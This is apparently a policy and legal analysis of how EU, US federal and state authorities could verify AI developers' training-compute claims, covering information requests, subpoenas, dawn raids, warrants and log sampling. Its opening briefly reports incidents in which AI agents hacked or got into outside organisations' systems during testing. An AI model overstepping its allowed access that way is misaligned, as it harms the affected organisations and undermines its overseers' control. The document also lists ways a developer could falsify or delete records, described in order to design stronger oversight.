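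The next requests concerned the summer's security incidents, in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face and an Anthropic model got into the systems of three outside organisations during testing. Constantin (2026), citing Euronews, reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office found these documents insufficient and sent formal requests. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by late November the Commission had also asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, how the companies had changed their practices, and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor.

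The Commission could open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission would say only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. It can use Articles 91 and 92 without opening proceedings, so the requests are valid either way. Some lawyers doubt that the Act covers the incidents, since they happened during testing and may fall under the research exemption.

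The subjects that the Commission has made public do not include training compute, but the requests themselves are confidential and may include a question about it. Mätzler writes that the requests show the Office expects providers to have checked whether their models meet the criteria for systemic risk. The main criterion is the compute threshold, but a provider can confirm that it has checked without showing the records behind the figure. The law firm Wilson Sonsini advises providers to make sure that their documentation is complete, up to date and internally consistent, and the false file in the example is at least internally consistent.

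Uuk describes an open letter to EU leaders in which The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, three organisations that work on AI policy, point out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. The organisations want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims, including those about compute.

The AI Office is considering closer access for at least some purposes. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November, invited experts to a workshop in January 2027 on "embedded" evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company for an extended period with access similar to an employee's. The possible access it lists includes unreleased models, training data, monitoring systems and advance notice of new training methods, but not scheduler logs. Even without those logs, an evaluator working inside the company on day 12 would probably notice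 that the training run had not ended.

### Limits that the courts have set in competition cases

No EU court has yet ruled on an Article 91 request. When one does, it will probably look to competition law, where the Commission has been sending similar requests since the 1960s and companies have often challenged them.

The main limit on the Commission's requests is necessity. Under the test in *SEP v Commission* (1994), the Commission must reasonably be able to suppose, when it sends the request, that the information will help it decide whether the suspected infringement took place. The test is not very demanding. Article 91 also uses the word "necessary", but it refers to what the Commission needs to assess compliance and does not require it to suspect anybody. This suggests that the Commission could ask every provider just under the threshold for its scheduler log as a routine check. A request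 for a provider's plans for its next three models would be harder to defend.

The Commission must also explain why it needs the information it requests. In *HeidelbergCement v Commission* (2016), the Court of Justice annulled a request that asked a cement producer a very large number of questions on very different subjects. The Commission had been investigating for more than two years, but it described the suspected infringement too briefly and vaguely for the company to see why the questions were necessary. A request about a compute claim would probably be specific enough if it named the model, the threshold and the discrepancy in a sentence, but probably not if it asked 100 questions and gave its purpose only as "to assess compliance with the AI Act".

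In *Orkem v Commission* (1989), the Court held that the Commission may require a company to provide facts and existing documents even if they help to prove an infringement, but may not force the company to admit one. The Commission could therefore ask the developer in the example how many chips the job held on day 20 and demand the log that shows it, but could not ask the developer to confirm that it had deliberately evaded its duty to notify. The total compute is a fact, so the developer would probably have to state it, even though a figure of 2.1 × 10^25 would nearly prove the infringement.

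The most useful precedent for scheduler logs is a dispute between the Commission and Facebook, now Meta. In 2020, during two competition investigations, the Commission ordered the company to hand over internal documents containing certain search terms. Facebook objected that the terms would also pick up a lot of irrelevant material, some of it highly personal, such as employees' medical information. In October 2020 the President of the General Court suspended the order for such sensitive personal documents until the Commission had a safer way to examine them.

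The solution was a virtual data room where Facebook would put the sensitive documents. As few Commission officials as possible would examine them, with an equal number of the company's lawyers present. The officials would select what they considered relevant, and the lawyers could object before anything went into the case file. In *Meta Platforms Ireland v Commission* (2023), which Meta appealed, the General Court upheld the requests with this procedure in place. It rejected the argument that the search terms were too broad and found that the data room protected people's privacy well enough.

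A scheduler log for a whole cluster raises a similar problem, because most of its entries concern experiments unrelated to the disputed model. A developer could propose a data room in which officials search the log and copy only the entries they need. The Commission might refuse, because the Facebook ruling protected personal data, whereas companies generally have to give the Commission even their business secrets and rely on its duty to keep them confidential.

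The officials would also need to see records that the developer might prefer not to show them. If they looked only at the jobs labelled as training for the disputed model, they would find 11.6 days of work and see no reason to look further. To find the other 18.4 days, they would have to read the entries that the developer had labelled as something else.

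## What US federal and state authorities can demand

Congress has never given a US agency a power over AI developers like the one in Article 91. The federal government came closest when President Biden used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to order developers to report on their training runs. California and New York have since adopted that order's threshold of 10^26 operations in their own laws, but not its requirement to report training runs.

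### The federal attempt to collect compute reports

Executive Order 14110, of 30 October 2023, required the Commerce Department to collect two kinds of report. A company training, or planning to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations had to describe the work, explain who held the weights and how it protected them, and share its safety test results. Anyone who acquired a very large computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power. From the cluster reports, the government would have known where a run of that size could take place, even if the developer never declared the run.

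In September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls and industry surveys, proposed to make the reports quarterly. A company would notify BIS if it had carried out a training run above 10^26 operations or planned one within six months. The threshold for reporting computing clusters was 10^20 operations a second, about what xAI's 100,000 H100s in Memphis could reach with 16-bit numbers. BIS would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. BIS expected the rule to cover at most 15 companies.

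Notice before a run would have given BIS time to request logs before the company created them. But each company would have decided for itself whether it had crossed the threshold, and the proposal included no audits or site visits. Heim and colleagues had already criticised the order for lacking spot checks and ways to gather evidence. BIS never finished the rule, because President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in January 2025.

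### What section 705 still allows

Trump cancelled the instruction to collect reports, but the power to require them came from Congress. Section 705 of the Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president, or an agency the president delegates to, require "any person" to keep records and submit reports, inspect their records and premises, and take sworn testimony.

On paper, Commerce's powers go well beyond Article 91 of the EU AI Act. Commerce could order a developer to keep its scheduler logs from the first day of training onward, which EU law doesn't expressly require. It could also question the engineer who ran the training job under oath and demand the invoice directly from the cloud company.

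Information demanded under the Defense Production Act must be necessary or appropriate for administering the Act, which includes studying whether American industry can support national defence. In 2024 BIS argued that the armed forces would come to depend on frontier models, so the government had to know how reliable and secure they were. Critics said Biden's executive order on AI used a law about emergency production to regulate AI safety, and Trump revoked the order before any court had ruled. BIS's argument seems good enough to justify a survey of the whole industry, but it would be weaker if Commerce demanded one developer's logs just to help California enforce a state law.

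The link to defence may be easier to show now. *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that Trump signed an order in June 2026 signalling more oversight of the most powerful models, at least on national-security grounds.

A new order on compute would have to name an agency and a defence purpose. Section 705 also requires officials to define the scope of each inquiry beforehand and make sure that no other responsible agency already has adequate data. The check for existing data should be easy, since neither federal nor state law currently requires developers to file compute figures with an American agency. To catch understated figures, the order would also have to cover developers somewhat below the threshold, which the 2024 proposal did not do.

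The Act's expiry could also prevent a new order. Congress extends most of the Act for a few years at a time, and its 2018 extension ran to 30 September 2025. A new order would have to rely on either a later extension or a clause in section 705 that continues the power for two years after the Act lapses. A company could contest the use of that clause, because the Act's expiry date also applies to section 705.

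The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can use section 6(b) of the FTC Act to order companies to file special reports on their business and practices. It doesn't need a national defence reason or any suspicion of wrongdoing. In January 2024 it sent such orders to five companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, about investments and partnerships in AI. It could probably also ask about training compute if it tied the question to competition or consumer protection.

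### How courts test a subpoena

An American agency generally has to go to court before it can punish a company for ignoring a subpoena. If the court orders the company to comply and the company still refuses, it is in contempt.

The Supreme Court set out the usual test for agency demands for information in *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950). The inquiry must be within the agency's authority, the demand must not be too indefinite, and the information must be reasonably relevant. The agency may investigate without evidence of a violation, simply to assure itself that there isn't one. *United States v. Powell* (1964), a tax case, added that the agency must have a legitimate purpose, not already have the information, and have followed its own procedures. Courts can also narrow a demand that would seriously disrupt a company's business, but handing over a scheduler log small enough to fit on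 a laptop would cause little disruption.

*Endicott Johnson v. Perkins* (1943) suggests that a developer could not block a subpoena by claiming that its training compute is below the law's threshold, when that is the figure the agency wants to check. In that case, a shoe manufacturer with government contracts refused to give the Labor Secretary payroll records from factories that it believed the contracts did not cover. The Supreme Court held that the trial court should have enforced the subpoena without first deciding whether the factories were covered. In *Oklahoma Press v. Walling* (1946), it took the same approach to newspapers that disputed whether a federal wage law applied to them.

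These cases only help an agency that has a subpoena power to begin with.

### California's SB 53

SB 53 applies to any developer that has trained or started to train a frontier model, including a developer that intends to pass 10^26 operations in a run still under way. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, the developer must publish a transparency report with each new model. The report must give the developer's website and a way to contact the developer, along with the model's release date, languages, output types, intended uses and any restrictions on use. It doesn't have to mention training compute.

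Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, counting affiliates, must also publish and follow a safety framework and add summaries of their risk assessments to the transparency report. They must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of the risks from using their own models internally. None of these documents has to include a compute figure either.

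The threshold therefore determines which developers have duties, but no developer has to report its compute figure. In California, a developer that used 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP but calculated 9.6 × 10^25 because it understated its utilisation would not have to send anyone the false figure. It could publish nothing, like a developer that had actually used 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

The developer would also have some room to argue about the total. SB 53 counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. It does not mention synthetic data or specify a calculation method or margin of error. If the developer had used a fifth of the 1.2 × 10^26 operations to generate training data, it could leave them out and arrive at 9.6 × 10^25 without falsifying anything.

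Only California's Attorney General can sue for civil penalties under SB 53, and only large frontier developers are liable for them. The Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and risk summaries, but the law gives it no power to demand documents or enter a building. The law prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk. A false compute figure might count as one if the developer used it to show that a model was harmless, but the law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. The only records the law requires developers to keep are of information they redact from published documents, so it wouldn't require them to keep a scheduler log.

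The Attorney General can, however, use sections 11180 and following of California's Government Code, which let the head of a state department investigate possible violations of law and subpoena records and testimony. The state's Supreme Court applied a test like *Morton Salt*'s to such subpoenas in *Brovelli v. Superior Court* (1961). The Attorney General could probably subpoena both the developer's logs and the cloud company's invoices, since the power is not limited to the company under suspicion.

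The state could get more evidence by suing the developer. In discovery, the stage before trial when each side can demand evidence from the other, the state could question engineers under oath and ask to inspect the developer's property, including a data centre. But it would need a good reason to sue before seeing any of this evidence.

An employee could supply that reason. SB 53 protects staff who report violations to the Attorney General, but only if their job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who schedules training jobs probably would not qualify and would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

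The legislature requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after, whether to change the definition of a frontier model. The department must consider whether anyone other than the developer can verify which models are covered. It could recommend that developers near the threshold file their figures, but only the legislature could require this.

### New York's RAISE Act

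New York's governor signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Its definitions of frontier models and large developers match California's, as do most of its publication duties. The Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers, will administer the law through a new office.

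The main difference for compute claims is that large developers must file a disclosure statement. Under the text that the New York State Senate (2026) printed in January, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current statement on file. The developer must list its offices, its main owners and the people who will answer official questions, and must supply "all the information required by the office". The codified section, New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), uses the same phrase.

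The office could therefore add a box for each model's training compute and ask how the developer calculated it. It may also consider further reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency. This makes New York the more promising of the two states, although the office doesn't have to ask for compute.

A form like this would still miss developers that report no frontier models, because they don't have to file. The office could try to require a short report from every developer above, say, 5 × 10^25 FLOP, but a developer might object that the law's duties begin at 10^26. The office must publish a list of developers that have filed, so outsiders could at least notice if a well-known company was missing.

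Like California's law, New York's RAISE Act contains no power to subpoena logs or enter premises. The Attorney General, who can sue for violations, has a general subpoena power under section 63(12) of New York's Executive Law to investigate repeated or persistent illegality in business. Running a frontier model for months without filing might well count as persistent illegality. New York courts also expect some basis for the investigation, which makes their test a little stricter than *Morton Salt*. A tip from an engineer would probably be enough, but a routine check on every developer near the threshold might not be. It is less clear whether the Department of Financial Services could use the subpoena powers it has over banks and insurers, because the Act belongs to a different body of law.

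The New York State Senate's bill on accredited verifiers, published in May, would let the office decide how much access a developer must give its verifier. The office and the Attorney General could read the verifier's full report on request. But this bill, too, covers only large frontier developers.

### Making a developer prove that it is below 10^26 FLOP

Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act lets anyone make a developer prove that its model is below the threshold of 10^26 operations. A state attorney general can probably get the developer's records with a general subpoena, but would have to prove in court that the model was above the threshold. If the developer had deleted its telemetry for ordinary reasons, the state might lose.

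The subpoena would also have to cover the right records. About 83 million H100-hours amount to 1.2 × 10^26 operations at 40% utilisation, but 9.6 × 10^25 at 32%. A scheduler log would show the hours accurately but would be consistent with both totals. The attorney general would also need the measured utilisation, or the parameter and token counts for the other formula, and someone who could interpret them.

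| Power | Section 705, with a new order | California | New York, from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine compute reports | Yes | No | Possible, from large frontier developers |
| Logs from a developer that claims to be below 10^26 | Yes, for a defence purpose | Probably, by the Attorney General's subpoena | Probably, if there is some basis for suspicion |
| Records from the cloud company | Yes | Probably | Probably |
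| Order to keep logs | Yes | Not in SB 53 | Possibly, by a new rule |
| Entry to a data centre | Yes, usually with a warrant if the company refuses | Through discovery in a lawsuit | Through discovery in a lawsuit |

The strongest powers in the table depend on a new order from the president. States can use their powers without one, but those powers are better suited to investigating a suspected violation than to regular checks.

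### Federal bills in 2026

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. The draft included transparency duties, independent verification and a three-year ban on state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group complained the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety proposed so far, but thought the ban was so broad that the bill would do more harm than good as written.

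Obernolte introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July, with Trahan among its five original cosponsors, as Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps the 10^26 threshold and would let a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security raise it but not lower it, even if algorithms keep improving.

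The bill would give auditors far more access than SB 53 does. A "large" developer, one that had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years, would have to hire an auditor every year and give them timely access to the records, staff and systems they reasonably need. A "very large" developer, with revenue above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion over the same period, would also need a licensed verifier, who would report at least every six months. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce a verifier's findings, and could see the unredacted report and its supporting materials on request. If those materials included training logs, the government could read them without a subpoena.

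The auditors would check how well a developer manages catastrophic risk, but the bill doesn't tell them to recalculate the developer's training compute. An auditor at a company with one declared frontier model could reasonably ask about its other models, because the safety framework must apply to all the company's frontier models. However, a developer that claims to have no frontier models would not need an auditor, and the bill contains no power to subpoena its logs or inspect its clusters.

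This could cause trouble in an emergency. The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend work on a frontier model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary would have to show at a hearing that adequate evidence supports the order. A developer could reply that its model used only 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP and so is not a frontier model. The Secretary might then have to use section 705 to get the logs.

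The FRONTIER Act would also stop states from imposing or enforcing new obligations on developers about catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. This ban would have no end date. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law as targets. Laws that apply to businesses in general would survive, so state attorneys general would keep their subpoena powers. But they could no longer enforce most of the state duties that give them a reason to investigate a compute figure. They could still sue for some violations of the federal law if they opted in to receive reports under it.

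Senators were negotiating a separate bill in September. The draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, according to a Reuters report relayed in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

Eleven AI bills cleared committee in summer 2026, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Any bill that Congress has not passed when its current term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. New York's law takes effect two days earlier, on 1 January.

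## Unannounced inspections of premises

A developer that receives an Article 91 request or an American subpoena has days or weeks to prepare its records. In the example, it could use that time to relabel 18.4 days of training as research, or to delete the scheduler log and blame a default setting. An unannounced inspection removes most of that time. The AI Office has no express power to enter premises over a model, so EU competition law is the best guide to how such an inspection would work.

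### How a dawn raid works

The European Commission can inspect companies that it suspects of fixing prices or abusing a dominant position. Lawyers call these visits dawn raids because the inspectors arrive early in the morning. A company may turn the inspectors away if they bring only a written authorisation, as McCann FitzGerald's *A New Dawn for Dawn Raids* explains, but it must let them in if they bring a formal decision under Article 20(4) of Regulation 1/2003.

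According to the regulation's text on EUR-Lex (2009), that decision must state the subject and purpose of the inspection, the date it begins, the possible fines and the company's right to go to court. No judge has to approve the decision. If the company resists, the police can help. Where national law requires a warrant for police help, a national judge checks that the decision is authentic and that the use of force is neither arbitrary nor excessive. The judge may ask why the Commission suspects the company, but may not demand the Commission's file or question whether the inspection is necessary. The Commission can apply for the warrant in advance in case the company resists.

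Article 21 covers other places, including the homes of managers and staff. The Commission must reasonably suspect that records relevant to a serious violation are kept there, and a national judge must authorise the visit beforehand. Inspectors in a home may search and copy records, but they may not seal rooms or demand explanations. They might therefore visit an engineer who kept a copy of the scheduler log on a home computer.

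According to the European Commission's *Explanatory note on Commission inspections pursuant to Article 20(4)* (2024), inspectors can enter and occupy a company's offices without waiting for its lawyers. The company may call its lawyers, but the inspectors will accept only a short delay before they start reading records. They can seal rooms and records for as long as the inspection requires. They can also search servers, cloud services, laptops and phones, and use their own software to recover deleted files. The company's representatives may watch but not interfere.

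The company must also help inspectors, who can tell its staff to run commands, block user accounts, disconnect computers from the network and provide administrator access. It must preserve its evidence as soon as it receives the decision, and the Commission can fine it up to 1% of its annual turnover if anyone deletes records, even through negligence. According to Mondaq's *Dawn raids*, the Commission fined two Czech energy companies €2.5 million in 2012 for obstructing an inspection, partly because they had failed to block an email account.

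Inspectors may ask any employee to explain facts or documents related to the inspection, and may record the answer. If the employee had no authority to speak for the company, the company gets a deadline to correct what they said. The Commission adds the correction to the recorded answer. If an engineer told an inspector that the run "took about a month" and the company's lawyers later changed this to 11.6 days, the Commission would still have a useful record of the engineer's answer. The Commission can't get that kind of answer with a request under Article 91.

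### Limits on the subject of a search

Before a raid, the Commission needs "sufficiently serious indicia", the EU courts' term for evidence that makes an infringement plausible without proving it. LexBlog describes two 2025 judgments in which the General Court, the lower of the two EU courts, examined this standard. In the *Red Bull* case, a competitor had sent the Commission an 80-page complaint, followed by five detailed supplements. The Court held that a coherent written complaint can be enough on its own. The Commission did not have to check it with third parties first, since doing so could have warned Red Bull.

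In *Michelin*, the Commission used software to search several hundred thousand earnings calls for pairs of words that might signal future prices. The software flagged the tyre industry, and officials then read the transcripts and found suspicious remarks. The Court accepted this method but annulled the part of the decision that concerned an earlier period, because the evidence did not cover that period. Noerr's *AI-assisted analysis of companies' public communications triggers EU Commission's antitrust Dawn Raids* (2025) concludes that the evidence must relate to the period under investigation.

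A similar screen for AI, comparing each model's performance with its reported compute, might be enough to choose which developers to examine, but probably not to justify a raid. If an engineer wrote that the run lasted 30 days, the letter would be much stronger evidence. It would support a search for records of that run, but not for records of every model the company had trained since 2023.

The stated subject also limits what inspectors may look for once they are inside. In March 2011 the Commission raided the German railway company Deutsche Bahn over suspicions that it gave its subsidiaries preferential rebates on electricity for trains. As Wolters Kluwer's *Dawn raids* explains, the officials already knew about a separate complaint concerning a subsidiary called DUSS. They found documents about DUSS, and the Commission issued a second inspection decision while they were still in the building,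 then a third in July.

The Court of Justice ruled in 2015 that the Commission had not needed a judge's permission, because a court could review the inspection afterwards. But it found the first inspection irregular because the briefing had directed the inspectors' attention to something outside their stated subject, so they had not found the DUSS documents by chance. The Court annulled the second and third decisions. An AI inspection would have the same flaw if inspectors came to check one model after a briefing on rumours about another.

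The Commission can also lose a case by failing to record interviews before an inspection. In 2017 it raided several French supermarket groups, including Casino and Intermarché, based partly on unrecorded interviews with their suppliers. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court sets aside in part the judgments of the General Court* (2023), the Commission must record any interview meant to collect information about the subject of an investigation, even before it formally opens one. The Court annulled the inspection decisions because too little evidence remained without the interviews. An official who phones a whistleblower at an AI company to ask how long a training run lasted should therefore record the call.

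Companies usually challenge a raid only after it has happened. LexBlog counts eight appeals from more than 40 raids since 2015. But the court's review can be thorough. Steptoe's *Dawn raids by the European Commission* reports that in *Red Bull*, the General Court called for the Commission's evidence in order to examine it.

### Copying first and reading later

Inspectors can't read a modern company's files in a few days, so they copy them. The main precedent concerns Nexans, a French maker of electric cables. According to Wolters Kluwer's *European Commission dawn raids*, inspectors discovered on the third day of a raid that somebody had deleted files from an employee's hard drive after the inspection began. They recovered some of the files and made three copies of the drive. They left one copy with the company's lawyers and took the other two to Brussels in a sealed envelope, which they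 opened there a month later.

Nexans argued that the inspectors should have examined the data before copying it and done all their work at the company's premises. *European Commission's Investigative Powers In Dawn Raids Clarified* (Vanhanen, 2020) explains why the Court of Justice rejected both arguments. Copying first does not harm a company's rights if the Commission later keeps only what is relevant, and working in Brussels spares the company a longer visit. The inspection must start at the company but can finish elsewhere. Under the Commission's note, the company may attend when officials open the envelope and search the data.

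LexBlog reports that inspectors took five terabytes of data from Red Bull and then asked for another 16.6. The examination in Brussels lasted several weeks, and Red Bull asked the Commission to pay its legal fees for that part. The General Court rejected the claim in April 2026 because the company would have needed lawyers wherever the inspection took place, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Antitrust investigations* (2026). EU Law Radar reports that Red Bull has appealed.

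In July 2026 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a national competition authority may seize business emails without a judge's prior permission if the law sets strict limits and a court can fully review the seizure afterwards. The Court's *Inspections by a competition authority* (2026) explains that access to phones and computers that people also use privately needs prior review by a court or an independent body. In a 2024 note, the Commission claims the power to search private devices that staff use for work when inspectors find them on the premises. The ruling concerned Portugal's authority, but the same Charter of Fundamental Rights binds the Commission, so the Commission will probably have to change that practice. If engineers get alerts about failed training jobs on their own phones, inspectors should get approval before searching those phones.

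### Inspections of online platforms

Newer EU laws extend the same procedure to large technology companies. Under Article 23 of the Digital Markets Act, which covers "gatekeeper" platforms, and Article 69 of the Digital Services Act, inspectors can enter premises, copy records, seal rooms and question staff. They can also bring outside experts and require explanations of a company's IT systems, algorithms and data handling, which would help officials unfamiliar with scheduler databases. The Digital Services Act also allows inspections of third parties, and a similar power in the AI Act would let inspectors visit the cloud company.

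Both acts also let the Commission order a company to retain documents. The Commission is considering a separate preservation power for competition cases, and has asked for views on fully remote inspections and compulsory interviews. Mayer Brown's *A new dawn for dawn raids* (2026) predicts a draft in the first half of 2027, and reports that nobody at a conference on the subject wanted remote inspections. Participants worried about the difference between searching a copy that a company has made and searching its live systems. For a compute audit, an inspector would rather search the live systems, because a dishonest developer would edit the copy.

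Inspectors often arrive at an office and find that the data is somewhere else, according to discussion at the same conference. Under the Commission's "access principle", inspectors may see whatever the inspected entity can access, regardless of where the servers are or who owns them (OECD, 2018). This would work well at an office of engineers who can open the scheduler, but would be much less useful at a European sales office whose staff have no accounts on it.

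### Banks and brokers

Financial supervisors depend less on surprise because they visit regularly. American law requires a full on-site examination of every insured bank at least once a year, or every 18 months for smaller banks in good condition. Examiners work at the largest banks all year round. The European Central Bank can make unannounced inspections of the large euro-area banks it supervises, but it also has permanent teams monitoring each one.

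Banks and stockbrokers accept inspection as a condition of doing business. A bank that refuses supervision can't keep its charter, and section 17 of the Securities Exchange Act opens an American stockbroker's records to reasonable examination at any time. Brokers that deal with the public must generally belong to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which can suspend a member that refuses to hand over records. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) also requires brokers to store electronic records so that nobody can alter them, or to keep a complete trail of every change. If a firm can't change its records undetected, an examiner can announce a visit weeks ahead.

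Developers don't need a licence to train a model, so a regulator has none to withdraw. The closest equivalent is New York's disclosure statement. From 2027, a large developer will need a current one to operate a frontier model in the state. New York would need a new law to make inspections a condition of filing.

Regular access does not guarantee a good check. The SEC examined or investigated Bernard Madoff's firm five times before his fraud collapsed in 2008. Its Inspector General reported in 2009 that the staff had never verified his trades with an independent third party, and that doing so would have shown that the trades did not exist. An inspector checking a compute claim would make a similar mistake by spending a month reading the developer's logs without asking the cloud company for its invoice.

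### When American inspectors need a warrant

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches. In 1975 an inspector from OSHA, the federal workplace-safety agency, arrived at a plumbing and electrical business in Idaho. The owner, Bill Barlow, asked whether anyone had complained. Nobody had, and the inspector explained that the firm's name had come up in the agency's selection process. Barlow refused to let him in without a warrant, and in *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978) the Supreme Court ruled that he had the right to refuse.

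The Court made the warrant fairly easy to get. The agency needed only a reasonable plan for choosing whom to inspect, based on neutral criteria, and not evidence of a violation at that firm. A regulator with inspection powers could, for instance, draw at random from all clusters above a certain size, though it could not pick a developer because its chief executive had criticised the governor. The agency could also apply for the warrant without telling the company, so the inspection would still be a surprise.

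The Court makes an exception for "closely regulated" industries, whose owners expect officials to look in. *New York v. Burger* (1987) concerned a junkyard in Brooklyn where police, without a warrant, had searched for stolen cars. The Court allowed the search and set three conditions for such inspections:

- The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the industry.
- Inspections without a warrant must be necessary to make the rules work.
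- The law must give owners fair notice that inspections will happen and limit their time, place and scope.

In *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) the Court read the exception narrowly. The city required hotels to keep a register of their guests and show it to the police on demand, and a hotelier who refused could go to jail. The Court voted five to four to strike down the requirement to show the register, because hotels had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review a demand before they faced punishment. It held that hotels were not a closely regulated industry, although cities had long licensed them. The majority noted that the Court had recognised only four such industries: alcohol sales, firearms dealing, mining and junkyards.

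A scheduler log is similar to a hotel register because both routinely record who used a chip or a room, and for how long. The Court also said that an officer who reasonably suspects tampering can guard the register until a hearing, which is a useful safeguard. For a computer log, officials might seal a copy until a judge had ruled. The developer could argue that the copying is itself a seizure, so a statute should expressly authorise it.

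The argument for treating an AI data centre as closely regulated is based on risk. In *Patel* the majority said that hotels pose no clear and significant risk to the public, whereas state and federal lawmakers have justified their AI bills by pointing to catastrophic harm. The industry also doesn't need to be old, since *Burger* treated junkyards as a new branch of the long-regulated trade in second-hand goods. Lower courts have extended the exception to industries such as trucking and pharmacies.

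But present AI law looks too thin to justify inspections without a warrant. California and New York mostly require developers to publish and report information, and *Patel* treated much heavier regulation as ordinary. A data centre may also hold the servers of hospitals, shops and banks, whose owners never agreed to inspections for AI. A regulator would also find it hard to show that seeking a warrant would defeat the purpose of an inspection, because it can get one in secret.

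A court today would probably not apply the warrant exception for closely regulated industries to AI training clusters. It might do so if Congress licensed large clusters, required their operators to keep logs, and limited inspectors to those logs and the chips. Even then, the exception would probably add little to a *Barlow's* warrant, which takes the regulator a few hours to get and places no burden on the developer.

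### What inspectors would do at a training cluster

If inspectors arrived at the developer in the example with a valid decision or warrant, they would want to copy data from several systems. The developer could alter some of these systems much faster than others.

| Where | What inspectors would take | What a developer could do with a day's warning |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduler database | Every job entry for the year, and any backups | Relabel or delete entries with one command |
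| Monitoring server | Chip activity and power readings | Shorten the retention period so that old readings disappear |
| Model storage | A list of checkpoints, with dates and hashes | Delete the late checkpoints |
| Code repository | The run's settings and their history | Rewrite the history, though engineers' laptops may hold the original |
| Email and chat | Messages from the weeks of the run | Delete some, and probably miss others |
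| The machine hall | A count of chips, with serial numbers | Very little, since moving 20,000 chips takes far longer |

Inspectors should secure the scheduler database first because it is the most useful record and the easiest to change. They could have the company block every account that can edit it. They should not disconnect the cluster, because stopping 20,000 chips would cost $40,000 an hour at the $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier, and a judge might well call that excessive.

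Inspectors could copy the 86 gigabytes of minute-by-minute entries from the example in about 12 minutes over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. They do not need to copy the checkpoints themselves, which contain the model's weights.

Inspectors could also count the servers in the hall. At eight chips to a server, 20,000 chips fill 2,500 servers, which a small team could count in a day. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes that inspectors install cameras to make sure declared chips stay where they are. It warns that a developer could spread a run over several smaller sites, so inspectors who visit only the largest building might miss most of it.

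In the example, a count would confirm the developer's figure of 20,000, because the lie is about time. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, reach a similar conclusion about data centres in general. They think that inspections can establish a site's size, but that detecting a forbidden training run there would probably require chips that log their own activity. They treat visits to the developer, which include interviews and reviews of documents and code, as a separate method. A compute inspection would need both kinds of visit, ideally on the same morning, so that office staff cannot warn the data centre.

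Arriving unannounced does not help inspectors detect a false label that the developer applied while the run was still going. In that case, they would have to look for records that nobody thought to falsify, such as a message from day 20 complaining that the training run had crashed again.

### How many records to check

A cluster's log may contain thousands of jobs, and checking one properly means comparing its entry with code, checkpoints and invoices. Inspectors can check a random sample instead of every job. Suppose 20 of a log's 1,000 entries are false. The chance that the first entry checked is accurate is 980/1,000, the chance that the next is accurate too is 979/999, and so on. Multiplying these fractions gives the chance of finding no false entries, which falls just below 5% at the 138th entry. Checking about 140 entries therefore gives a 95% chance of finding at least one that is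 false.

A good approximation for other cases is:

sample size ≈ (1 − 0.05^(1/K)) × (N − (K − 1)/2)

N is the total number of entries and K the number of false ones. With 20 false entries in 1,000, the formula gives a sample of 0.139 × 990.5 ≈ 138 entries. If only five are false, the inspectors need to check about 450, and if one is false, 950. The size of the log matters much less than the share of false entries. With 200 false entries among 10,000, still 2%, a sample of about 150 is enough.

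The calculation assumes that the inspectors choose the sample and recognise every false entry they check. If they recognise only half, they need to check roughly twice as many entries. The calculation also gives every job the same weight, which is a serious flaw here because a scheduler might record the whole disputed run as one job among 1,000, alongside hundreds of ten-minute tests.

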